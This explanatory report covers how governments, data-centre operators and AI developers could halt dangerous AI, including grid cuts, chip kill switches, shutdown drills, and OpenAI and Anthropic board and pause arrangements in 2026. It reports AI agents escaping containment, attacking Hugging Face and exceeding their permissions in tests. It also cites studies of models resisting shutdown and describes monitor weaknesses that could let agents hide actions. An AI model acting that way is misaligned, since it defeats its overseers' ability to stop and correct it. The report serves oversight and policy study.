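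Courts may also resist a creative reading of those powers. In September 2026 a federal appeals court in Washington struck down an Energy Department order that had delayed the closure of a Michigan coal plant. The judges wrote that the department's idea of an emergency "invites frequent federal interventions" that the law doesn't support, according to Howland (2026), in *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*. That case was about keeping a plant open, and judges might be more sympathetic if an AI were attacking hospitals. But a utility's lawyers would consider the ruling when advising whether to obey an emergency order. Since 2015 the Energy Secretary has also had the power to protect the grid once the president declares a grid security emergency. That power might cover an AI that attacked the grid itself.

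Texas has gone furthest in requiring equipment that can cut a site's power. According to theCUBE Research, a 2025 law requires new sites that draw 75 megawatts (MW) or more to have the equipment their utility needs to disconnect them when the state's grid runs dangerously short of power. The utility acts on the grid operator's instruction. Texas could also allow this equipment to be used in an AI emergency, but that would only disconnect the site from the grid.

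### Two power disturbances in Virginia

Data centres in Northern Virginia have lost or dropped their grid connection in large numbers more than once, and backup power took over. On the evening of 10 July 2024, a failed part on a transmission line caused six brief faults in 82 seconds. None lasted longer than 66 thousandths of a second. Data centres drawing about 1,500 MW left the grid, and about 1,260 MW of that demand stayed away for hours, according to NERC's *Incident Review*. (NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, sets reliability standards for the grid.)

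The centres had disconnected themselves. Their batteries take over instantly when the voltage drops and last long enough to start a generator. Some sites use a heavy spinning flywheel instead of batteries. Many sites also count disturbances, and after about three in a minute they switch to backup power until someone reconnects them by hand.

A larger event followed at 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, after a mechanical failure on another line. Data centres drawing 2,970 MW switched to backup power. The sudden drop in demand raised the voltage on the grid, which caused a second group drawing about 1,100 MW to leave the grid as well. Total demand fell by about 3,800 MW, or nearly 4%, on the grid that PJM operates across much of the mid-Atlantic region. It took nine minutes to bring supply and demand back within the required limits.

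Nobody was trying to shut down the computers in either case, so these events don't show how long the sites would have lasted without the grid, which depends on their fuel. The agents that attacked Hugging Face gained wide administrative access in under 13 hours. Running at a site with 24 hours of diesel, they could have done this with more than 11 hours of fuel left.

An official could also order the operator to turn off the generators, but an operator willing to do that could just switch off the computers. Cutting grid power matters most when the operator refuses to cooperate, and in that case the generators would still be running. The cut could still limit how long the operator keeps the computers running, if nobody delivers more fuel. Officials would also have to avoid disconnecting too much at once, because the second wave in July began when the first upset the grid.

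Some new data centres won't have a grid connection to cut. *Keep Data Centers On The Grid* (Pomerantz, 2026) reports that Amazon is developing a 7,600 MW gas-powered site in West Texas, and that Microsoft and Chevron are developing one of about 2,000 MW nearby. To shut down sites like these, officials would have to go through the operator or its gas supplier.

### Copies of the weights and openly released models

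Shutting down one site doesn't stop a model whose weights are stored or running somewhere else. Developers keep multiple copies because they serve customers from several places, save earlier versions and give cloud companies copies to run. Cloud services are also built to survive the loss of a building, so when one data centre fails, software may automatically send its work to another. The same can happen in an emergency shutdown, because the software may not distinguish it from an ordinary fault.

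Each extra site makes a complete stop less likely. Suppose officials have a 95% chance of stopping any one site in time, and success at one has no effect on the others. Their chance of stopping all of them is 0.95 multiplied by itself once for each site:

| Sites running a copy | Chance of stopping all in time |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 77% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 20 | 36% |

Copying is also much faster than going to court. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer that in about 13 minutes. So a developer has to prevent unauthorised copying and keep an accurate list of authorised copies. OpenAI needed ten days in July to shut down the last known copy of its own research model.

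No such list can exist for an openly released model. The developer can stop offering the file, but it can't delete downloaded copies or make other people install a safety update. Somani and colleagues note that people can also modify these models and use them unmonitored, which makes early detection harder. Step 3 of the ladder is therefore unavailable for every copy outside the developer's own systems, and responders have to find whoever is running the dangerous copy.

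Stopping a particular agent that runs on an open-weight model is more feasible than recalling every copy of the model. A file on a disk does nothing until somebody runs it, and most people who download a model aren't causing an emergency. Responders can still stop an agent if they can find its computers and get the operator to act, but they can't assume that another won't start tomorrow. Open weights also help defenders, as they helped Hugging Face investigate the July attack. A developer can control every copy of an open-weight model only before release, so tests for dangerous abilities have to come earlier and be stricter than for a model it can withdraw.

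### The cost of stopping a service people need

Shutting down a model does more harm the more people rely on it. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) describe AI as becoming essential to running the American electricity grid, transport and communications. They expect it to replace human workers gradually, leaving people fewer chances to intervene or go back to the old way of working. The dependence is also mutual, because data centres need electricity and utilities increasingly need AI. Before shutting down a model to protect the grid, an official would have to know whether the grid's operators are using it.

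A hypothetical hospital network uses a model to sort 2,000 patient messages an hour. If nurses need 30 seconds to read each message, replacing the model would take almost 17 nurses doing nothing else, and the network probably doesn't have that many to spare on a Saturday night. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, advises organisations to plan for a shutdown. This network's plan might include simple rules, such as moving messages that mention chest pain to the front of the queue.

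Partial measures can reduce the damage. TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* describes throttling a system (slowing it down), then suspending it, then shutting it down, and suggests that customers consider such controls in their supplier contracts. Disabling one ability is often better. The hospital needs the model to read and label text, so a developer could stop it from running code or browsing the internet without affecting the patients.

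Throttling gives responders more time before serious harm occurs. An agent slowed to a tenth of its speed would, in principle, need 130 hours, or more than five days, to do what took the July agents 13 hours. But this only works if the model's speed limits the attack. Throttling does not affect a program that the agent has already left on another machine, and an agent with a single stolen password can do great harm at any speed. Throttling everyone would also slow the security teams that use the same model for defence.

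Developers need to build these options in advance. In June 2026, Anthropic cut off all its users because it had no way to cut off only the foreign ones.

Governments may be among the customers who depend on a data centre. The Justice Department intervened on xAI's side in a lawsuit over the gas turbines that power one of the company's data centres. The Defense Department called the site critical to national security and revealed that the military had used xAI's Grok model to fire thousands of missiles in the Iran war, according to DiGangi's *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit* (2026). Officials who depend on a data centre in wartime will be slow to order it shut, even with good evidence that they should.

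### Do models allow themselves to be shut down?

In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested whether AI models working on simple maths problems would allow themselves to be shut down. OpenAI's o3 prevented the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs when it was explicitly told to allow it, and in 79 of 100 runs without that instruction. In a larger Palisade study of 13 models later that year, some resisted shutdown in up to 97% of runs under certain conditions.

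Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued that the instructions were ambiguous, so the models, which had a job to finish, might not have understood that the shutdown was more important. When the researchers made that priority clear, the resistance in their tests disappeared. Palisade found that clearer wording greatly reduced resistance but didn't eliminate it in every model. More recently, TechRound reported that researchers at Berkeley saw seven leading models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude 4.5, act to avoid a shutdown.

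The DeepMind criticism is a good reason to doubt that o3 wanted to survive. It is less reassuring about emergencies, because a model that blocks a shutdown through a misunderstanding is still running. Real instructions are often ambiguous too, and few customers think to specify that a shutdown command takes priority over an unfinished task. However, models in these tests could interfere with the mechanism meant to stop them. The results are a warning about controls within a model's reach, but they provide little evidence about whether a technician can open a circuit breaker in a locked room.

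### Registers, court orders, chip controls and drills

A register of computing sites would help establish where an agent is running. ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'* warns that someone who notices a serious problem in another company's system could need hours or days to reach the right people and persuade them to act. A useful register would therefore give each site's address, name a contact who answers at night, describe the site's network links and backup power, and record who can cut each of them.

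Deciding which sites to include is harder. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) proposes criteria based on a site's computing capacity. A high threshold would cover the sites that train frontier models but miss many that can run them. A server with eight advanced chips draws roughly 10 kilowatts, and a few such servers can run a large model. The 75-megawatt threshold in Texas is more than a thousand times what those few servers draw. Requiring every small server room to register would be expensive and intrusive, so the cloud and data centre companies that lease out space might have to keep records of their smaller customers instead.

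Grid regulators may create part of a register as they work to keep the grid reliable. When PJM reviewed the July disturbance, large computing sites didn't have to register with NERC or follow its reliability standards. The federal energy regulator had already told NERC to submit a first set of rules by the end of 2026. In November, NERC and PJM sent the regulator separate proposals (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). But a register built for grid reliability won't show which models a site runs, and it may leave out sites with their own gas plants. Any such list would also be valuable to spies and saboteurs, so officials would have to protect it.

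Finding the building where an agent runs doesn't identify the agent. Another bill in Congress, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would have the government's standards institute develop guidelines for controlling agents. Its co-sponsor Josh Gottheimer complains that nobody can see the agents in American networks or verify who built them, McEachran reports.

American federal courts don't rule on disputes that haven't happened yet, so a "prearranged" court order can't be issued in advance. Lawyers can draft the papers, courts can keep a judge on call, and officials can agree on what evidence they would bring. This preparation could reduce days of drafting to an hour. A federal judge can already issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, normally for up to 14 days. But the government needs a legal claim against the company, and if existing law doesn't provide a basis for one, only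 legislation could.

Contracts could avoid some of this. In the Brown scenario, the developer could have licensed its model on condition that it could suspend any modified version, and the data centre's lease could have allowed disconnection on a specified kind of warning. Neither step would then have required going to a judge in the middle of the night. The companies would want protection from lawsuits if they acted in good faith on a warning that proved false.

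Controls built into chips could work even if the operator refused to cooperate. Mark Nitzberg of Berkeley, quoted by Hall, suggests a "keep-alive" signal that each chip must receive every minute to keep working. HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* describes a slower version, in which a regulator would periodically renew each chip's digital licence and could revoke it. Both designs are fail-safe, because the chip stops working unless the signal keeps arriving or the licence is renewed.

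A shorter interval between signals would stop a rogue system sooner but leave less time to repair faults. With a one-minute signal, a rogue system could run for at most a minute after officials withdrew permission, but a two-minute fault at the signalling centre would shut off the chips in every hospital that depended on them. With a daily licence, engineers would have hours to repair a fault, but a rogue system might run for almost 24 hours. Chips already in use would lack the control unless somebody could add it.

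HotHardware points out that hackers or repressive governments could abuse such a switch. *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI* (Castro, 2024) objects that the switch would raise costs for American chipmakers and make users, especially foreign ones, fear that Washington could turn off their computers. Foreign buyers have had more reason to worry since the June order against Anthropic. Requiring several countries to agree before anyone could revoke a licence might reassure them, but would make the switch slower. Chip controls are worth developing for the largest sites, but governments shouldn't rely on them for the next emergency.

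Drills are the cheapest of these preparations and could begin now. Data centre operators already test whether backup power keeps their computers on, but a shutdown drill would test whether they can turn the computers off and how long each stage takes. The figures below are invented. They describe a drill that is based on the Brown scenario and starts once people know which agent to stop.

| Task | First drill | After preparation |
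|---|---|---|
| Find the building | 5 hours | 10 minutes |
| Reach someone who can act | 3 hours | 15 minutes |
| Establish the legal basis | 12 hours | 1 hour |
| Cut off the racks, including backup power | 1 hour | 30 minutes |
| Check for copies elsewhere | 24 hours | 6 hours |
| **Total** | **45 hours** | **7 hours 55 minutes** |

In this example, a register, a contact list and a lease clause together save more than 18 hours, while a faster circuit breaker would save less than an hour in either drill. After those improvements, checking for copies takes up three-quarters of the remaining time, so the participants should work on that next.

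Operators may reasonably refuse to switch off a live service just to practise. Chemical plants have the same problem with safety valves, so engineers sometimes move a valve only part of the way to check that it isn't stuck. A developer could do something similar by throttling a small share of its traffic for a minute, using the same people, credentials and commands that a full stop would need. OpenAI could also use harmless test runs to try out its planned tools for halting every run of a given type. Some drills should take place at night or on a weekend, with no warning to the people on call.

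## Company boards and promises to pause

The quickest way to stop a dangerous model is usually for its developer to do it, since that requires no court order or power cut. But a promise to stop does little unless the company keeps it even when stopping delays a product, angers investors or lets a competitor get ahead. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to commit themselves in advance. OpenAI relied mainly on a nonprofit board with power over the business, and Anthropic on a trust and a written policy about when to pause. In November 2023, OpenAI's board used its greatest power and fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he was reinstated within days.

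### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2023 the nonprofit's board still controlled the company that built and sold the models. Investors had no vote, and OpenAI had advised them to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". On Friday 17 November, four of the board's six members dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, which they could do without anyone else's permission. They wrote that he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

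Over the weekend, investors pressed for Altman's return. On Monday, Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to join him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to take those jobs unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors behind the dismissal, also signed. Many of the employees who signed also stood to gain from a planned sale of employee shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept a seat on the board.

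The board kept its legal authority throughout, but it could not stop staff, computing power and money from leaving. Helen Toner, another of the four, reportedly told executives that even the destruction of the company could be consistent with its mission. That position is coherent if destroying the company ends the work, but here the work would have moved to Microsoft, where no nonprofit board had any say over it.

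The crisis didn't test whether a board can halt a model for safety reasons. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed it for OpenAI and concluded in 2024 that the directors had acted within their discretion, and that they had dismissed the chief executive because trust had broken down, not because they were worried about product safety. The directors also explained so little that employees had few reasons to weigh against loyalty and money. Halting one model for a stated reason requires much less of a company's staff, because a few engineers carry it out and nobody has to choose a new employer. So a board's power to halt a release might survive a similar crisis, even though its power to dismiss a chief executive did not. The same pressures could still return if the halt lasted long enough to threaten the value of everyone's shares.

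### The 2025 restructuring and the committee that can halt releases

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and the sole right to appoint the company's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware let this go ahead after obtaining 20 concessions. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the concessions ensured that "safety will be prioritized" (*Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025).

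The most important concession is that, on safety and security, OpenAI's directors must consider only the company's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not the financial interests of stockholders. If a four-week delay to a new model would cost $1 billion in sales and remove a small risk of a serious accident, they could not count the lost sales as a reason to release the model, although directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could.

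Directors could probably still take money into account by appealing to the mission. They might argue that a poorer OpenAI would fall behind less careful rivals, which would be bad for humanity. The mission's wording does little to prevent this. OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured, as Gioino reports in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (2026).

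The Safety and Security Committee is largely responsible for applying the duty. When OpenAI (2024) announced the committee, Altman was one of its four members and it could only make recommendations to the full board. Later that year OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee with authority to delay releases, chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Since the restructuring it has been a committee of the Foundation. It can require the company to reduce a risk, including by halting a release, and it is supposed to have a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety. Kolter told the Associated Press, in an interview carried by Fortune (2025), that the committee's remit covers "the entire swath of safety and security issues", not only existential ones.

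It is less clear whether the committee can halt training or internal tests. The agreements let it oversee both model development and deployment, but the only explicit power they give it to stop anything is over releases. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so that power would not have applied. Not For Private Gain, a campaign by lawyers and advocates that has followed the restructuring, explains that the attorneys general define "safety and security issues" to include everything the committee's members do and decide. That definition settles the question for anything that reaches the committee, but it helps less with decisions that staff never send there, such as the one to restart the tests on 7 July.

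There is some evidence that the committee uses its power. In May 2026 Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit over OpenAI's change of structure, that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay". The committee had also held up other models by asking for more information before its final review, and Kolter recalled no pushback. This is sworn testimony from the person best placed to know, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed which models the committee delayed, why, or for how long. The length matters because a company may accept a delay of a few days without complaint but fight one of six months.

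### Overlapping boards and part-time overseers

A September report by the campaign Not For Private Gain (2026) argued that the committee may be unable to do its job. Its members are part-time directors, and the campaign found no public sign that the Foundation had hired anyone to help them oversee the company, although it had hired people to give away money. If five directors each gave the committee one day a week, they would together work as much as one full-time official, whereas OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents in a single test in July. Nobody outside the company knows whether the committee heard about the May and June warnings.

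The campaign's other main complaint was that every member of the Foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Two directors who joined both boards in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run businesses that are prominent OpenAI customers. The Foundation can remove the company's directors, but most of the board members voting on a removal would be company directors themselves.

One advantage of overlap is that a director who attends the company's meetings learns what it is building, while a separate board could end up as poorly informed as the regulators who approved Davis-Besse's extension. But Kolter, the committee's chair, sits only on the Foundation's board and has the right to observe the company's meetings, which shows that the two boards can be separated with little loss.

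OpenAI has answered these criticisms mostly through its actions. On 9 September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee, while at the company he is only a non-voting observer. The appointment met a requirement to add a second director who serves solely the nonprofit, about six weeks before the deadline. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and has also been a trustee at Anthropic. According to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026), he has said that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on course to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level.

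Christiano is still only one part-time member. He also advises the US government's AI testing centre and has had to withdraw from all its model evaluations and OpenAI business. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical campaign page, counts two nonprofit-only directors out of 11 and calls this the bare minimum. The appointment also didn't answer the complaint about staff. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, had described the nonprofit differently in court. Asked whether it had its own safety researchers, he replied that the company "does AI research and ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". The company can reasonably employ the researchers, but an overseer still needs a few people who can read their work and tell the committee when something is missing.

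### What OpenAI paused in August and September 2026

OpenAI paused some of its most valuable work after the Hugging Face incident. Much of that work was reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward. OpenAI had a second reason to pause on 7 August, when it decided that its next model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance.

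| Work | When it stopped | When it restarted | What OpenAI did before restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | Immediately after the incident | One workload at a time | Set up a more restricted way to run code, then reviewed each workload |
| Reinforcement learning for the latest models meant for release | Late July | After two weeks | Strengthened isolation, attacked its own defences and widened monitoring |
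| The largest planned training run | Before 18 August | 28 August | Put new safety and security requirements in place |
| Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | By 25 September | Training on 1 October | Closed the gap an agent had used and attacked its defences again |

The first three rows come mainly from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026). They describe a slowdown in which some work stopped completely. OpenAI continued smaller training runs under stricter controls, partly to gather evidence about how its models behaved. On 1 September it was still holding back some experimental runs.

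OpenAI hasn't said who made these decisions. Altman announced the slowdown as the company's own choice, writing that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outstripped safety (quoted in Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). The Safety and Security Committee may have been closely involved, but nothing published shows that it ordered a pause or had to approve a restart. If management alone stopped the training, the pauses show what the current managers were willing to do that summer, but they are little evidence of whether anybody could have made them do it.

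The pauses set OpenAI back, though it gave no dollar figure for the cost. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Astra's release had slipped by "a certain number of weeks". The new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the agents it monitors. Altman also told TIME that the company had moved a significant amount of computing power and many researchers to alignment and monitoring, according to The Deep View. These are bigger sacrifices than a company would make for publicity alone, though all except the monitoring are temporary.

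The conditions for restarting were weaker than the pauses. OpenAI had intended to update the Preparedness Framework with the necessary safeguards before any model became Critical. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI classed Astra as Critical without having made that update. OpenAI therefore wrote the requirements while the training was on hold and then decided that it had met them. The requirements may have been good, but a company in a costly pause has a strong incentive to write requirements it can meet.

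On 20 September, 23 days after the largest run restarted, another agent escaped. While training on a search task, it found that it could reach a public chatbot through DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) describes this as the first escape OpenAI had reported since improving its security. It did far less damage than the July attack. OpenAI reported that monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, people began reviewing it three minutes later, and they ended the run after two and a half hours.

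Two and a half hours is a large improvement on the 22 days OpenAI took in the summer to decide to stop its agents, but it is five times the company's new 30-minute limit for top-priority alerts. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that a kill switch had failed. If that caused the delay, OpenAI had fixed its slowest step, deciding to stop, but now had trouble carrying out the decision.

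OpenAI announced the second pause on 25 September. It would resume training only after confirming the repair and testing the system further, and it expected to "hit pause" again, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). The repair was more thorough than the one in early July. OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of their own test environments, fixed the previously unknown flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October.

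The public learned of the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened, from Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The day before, METR and Redwood Research had described weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier that year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

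### Anthropic's trust and its abandoned promise

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity" (quoted in Lévesque, 2026, *Public Good or Private Gain?*). Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to protect that purpose from its investors. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. They hold a special class of shares that lets them elect a growing number of Anthropic's directors, eventually a majority of the board.

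The trust cannot order Anthropic to stop training a model. It can appoint directors who might give that order, or who might dismiss a chief executive who refused. This power is slow and blunt. OpenAI's board used a similar one in 2023 when it dismissed its chief executive, but he was soon reinstated. OpenAI's committee, whatever its weaknesses, can halt a single release without changing who runs the company. Anthropic also allowed a large enough majority of stockholders to change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. One defence of this override is that such a trust was untried and might go wrong. But the override also lets investors, if enough of them agree, weaken a trust that is meant to restrain them.

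For a while Anthropic also had a more direct commitment. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, also from 2023, set out levels of dangerous capability and the protections each required. If a model's abilities outpaced the protections, Anthropic would pause training until the protections caught up, whether or not competitors paused too. But Anthropic's board could amend the policy after consulting the trust, so the commitment bound only the company's managers.

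In February 2026 Anthropic removed its promise to pause unilaterally. Under the revised policy, it would consider a delay mainly if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic argued that if the most careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. It also said that tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that some of the protections the policy required at higher levels might be beyond any single company, and that governments had not stepped in as it had hoped. In place of the pledge, it promised regular public reports on risk, a plan for improving its safeguards and more outside review.

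The first reason is the strongest, though its strength depends on the length of the pause. A company three months ahead can stop for two weeks and keep most of its lead, but stopping for six months would put it three months behind. Anthropic also knew about competitors when it made the promise in 2023, and a pledge to pause is most useful when others carry on, since a company needs no pledge to stop when everybody else does. The second reason supports a wider safety margin at least as well as it supports dropping the trigger. Still, it is better for a company that no longer intends to keep a promise to withdraw it openly than to ignore it, because outsiders can then stop relying on it.

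Six months later, Anthropic paused anyway, halting training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July. In one of them, its Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions during a British government security test. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also built a system to block apparent escape attempts, and that it cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. No policy had forced it to do this. Because OpenAI paused at about the same time, pausing put Anthropic at little competitive disadvantage, and both companies wanted to look careful as they prepared to sell shares to the public. These pauses therefore give little reason to think that either company would stop alone for months.

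Anthropic weakened its commitment when it dropped its promise to pause, but that doesn't show it is less safe than its rivals. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, repeats OpenAI's promise to slow or stop if continuing would pose an "unacceptable safety risk", but OpenAI decides what is unacceptable. Both companies now want the industry to agree on limits, which would remove the advantage to competitors that Anthropic gave as its reason for dropping the promise.

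### What outsiders can verify

Most of what outsiders can check about these arrangements is on paper.

| Arrangement | What outsiders can check | What they must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's duty to consider only its mission | The wording, and who sits on each board | What directors had in mind when they decided |
| Safety and Security Committee | Its members, and Kolter's testimony about two delays | Which models, for how long, and the contract behind its approval right |
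| OpenAI's training pauses | The dates and conditions OpenAI announced | Which runs stopped, and whether the repairs work |
| Anthropic's trust | The trustees and the directors they elect | What the trustees learn, and what advice they give |
| Anthropic's policy on pausing | The text and every change to it | Whether the company reads its test results honestly |

Companies' announcements can be hard to interpret. Axios reports that in mid-August Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. About two weeks later, it disclosed that it had paused some training for several weeks. The two statements may be consistent, because a company can judge a general pause unnecessary and still stop particular training runs for repairs. But nobody outside the company could have known in mid-August which runs were going ahead.

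OpenAI has two safety policies, and Not For Private Gain explains that the company faces penalties under California's SB 53 only for breaking the newer one, the Frontier Governance Framework. That policy omits the older one's commitment to stop developing a model that reaches Critical, and it mostly covers released models. The promise that would have mattered most in July is therefore harder to enforce. Checking whether OpenAI keeps its published commitments also takes effort. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September the Midas Project, a watchdog, said OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had promised, including for loss of control.

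California has more power in court. The state has sued both OpenAI and the Foundation over the Hugging Face attack, which the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI has yet to answer these allegations at trial. If the case proceeds, the state can demand internal documents and question witnesses under oath, which is how the public learned of the committee's two delays. Under the restructuring agreements, the attorney general may also hire experts at the Foundation's expense, though this power and the power to sue both work best after something has gone wrong.

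Outside assessors could check a pause while it was happening. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company, with procedures for talking to employees, settling disputes and publishing results. Checking a pause would be simpler than most of that work. A large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, and the software that assigns jobs to those chips logs each job. An assessor with access to the log could confirm that a named run had stopped, and announce a restart the same day instead of three weeks later. OpenAI would have to grant that access and agree not to withdraw it during a pause.

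## The November 2026 dispute over capability limits and handover

In September 2026 OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent escaped. On 30 November, in *People must remain in control of the future*, it proposed that AI companies agree in advance on how far they will let AI surpass people. The proposal concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than people at almost every kind of thinking. Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed it during an argument about *handover* (also called handoff), which means letting AI systems make decisions that people can no longer check or reverse.

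### OpenAI's two principles

Altman and Brockman want companies to limit how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and as people's own abilities grow. They also want a company to show that it has sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, quotes them as saying they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future.

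Parts of this are old. The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* describes an earlier essay in which Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wanted the public to set limits democratically. In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), OpenAI wrote that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to "robustly align and control them". That condition covered only deployment, whereas the new thresholds would apparently also restrict what a company builds for its own use. This matters because most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model OpenAI had never released.

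OpenAI did not propose a first limit or a timetable, or suggest who would check that companies comply and what would happen to one that didn't. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, adds that Altman and Brockman never mention government involvement. The Canadian education researcher Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way "of saying there are no limits".

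Downes is right about the text, since OpenAI could build any model it likes next year without contradicting it. OpenAI has an excuse for leaving out the number, because rivals would have suspected that any number it chose alone sat just above its next product. But it could have said who would check compliance and what the penalty would be without knowing the number. It also needed to say who may raise a limit, because a limit that "evolves" would not restrain anybody if companies could decide for themselves when to raise it. When OpenAI paused its own training, it set the conditions for restarting and then decided that it had met them.

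### Why alignment might not be enough

Most worries about superintelligence concern a system with the wrong goals, but OpenAI argues that humans might not be able to control even a perfectly aligned one. Altman and Brockman write that "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted by Faisal).

Suppose a finance ministry uses an aligned system to design tax policy. At first, it drafts options that officials can work through in a week. A few versions later, it produces a plan with 40,000 linked provisions, and the plan works. Officials must still approve each plan, and they still have the authority and capability to stop the system. But they can't tell a good plan from a bad one before its effects appear, so they approve everything. If an update damaged the system's goals, they would keep approving its plans because they would lack the information to know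 they should stop it.

One reply is that a perfectly aligned system would want people to stay in charge, so it would explain its plans honestly and slow down when they couldn't follow. That may well be true, but officials would have to know they had such a system, and they might not be able to tell an honest explanation from a persuasive false one.

Another reply is that people already rely on experts they don't understand. A patient can't check a surgeon's technique, but other surgeons can, and hospitals track patient deaths. A superintelligence's only peers would be other AI systems, so this reply works only if people can trust those systems.

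The argument does not show that intelligence relative to people is the right thing to limit. Chess programs have been far beyond human understanding for decades, and no one has lost control of anything because the programs can only propose chess moves. The finance ministry is in trouble because it turns the system's output into law. A limit on what very capable systems may do without a slower human check would address some of the same danger, and officials could write it without first defining intelligence.

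### How perplexity works

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on companies to slow down, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that risk prevention needed time to catch up with capabilities. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) points out that this raised the obvious question of how to measure the pace. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, offered an answer in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), proposing that companies compare their models by *perplexity*, a score of how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen.

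In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers have a language model predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across an enormous amount of text. They then score the model on new text by looking at the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. Here are two invented models predicting the words that follow "The kettle".

| Actual next token | Model A's probability | Model B's probability |
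|---|---|---|
| is | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| on | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| the | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| stove | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| **All four multiplied together** | **0.0156** | **0.16** |
| **Perplexity** | **2.83** | **1.58** |
| **Log-perplexity** | **1.04** | **0.46** |

For a text of *n* tokens,

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Model A has a perplexity of 2.83, which means its predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between 2.83 equally likely options. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1. OpenAI reports the natural logarithm of perplexity, which developers also call cross-entropy loss, or something equivalent. According to KIberblick, GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's internal source code. If that is a natural logarithm, its perplexity was about 2.7.

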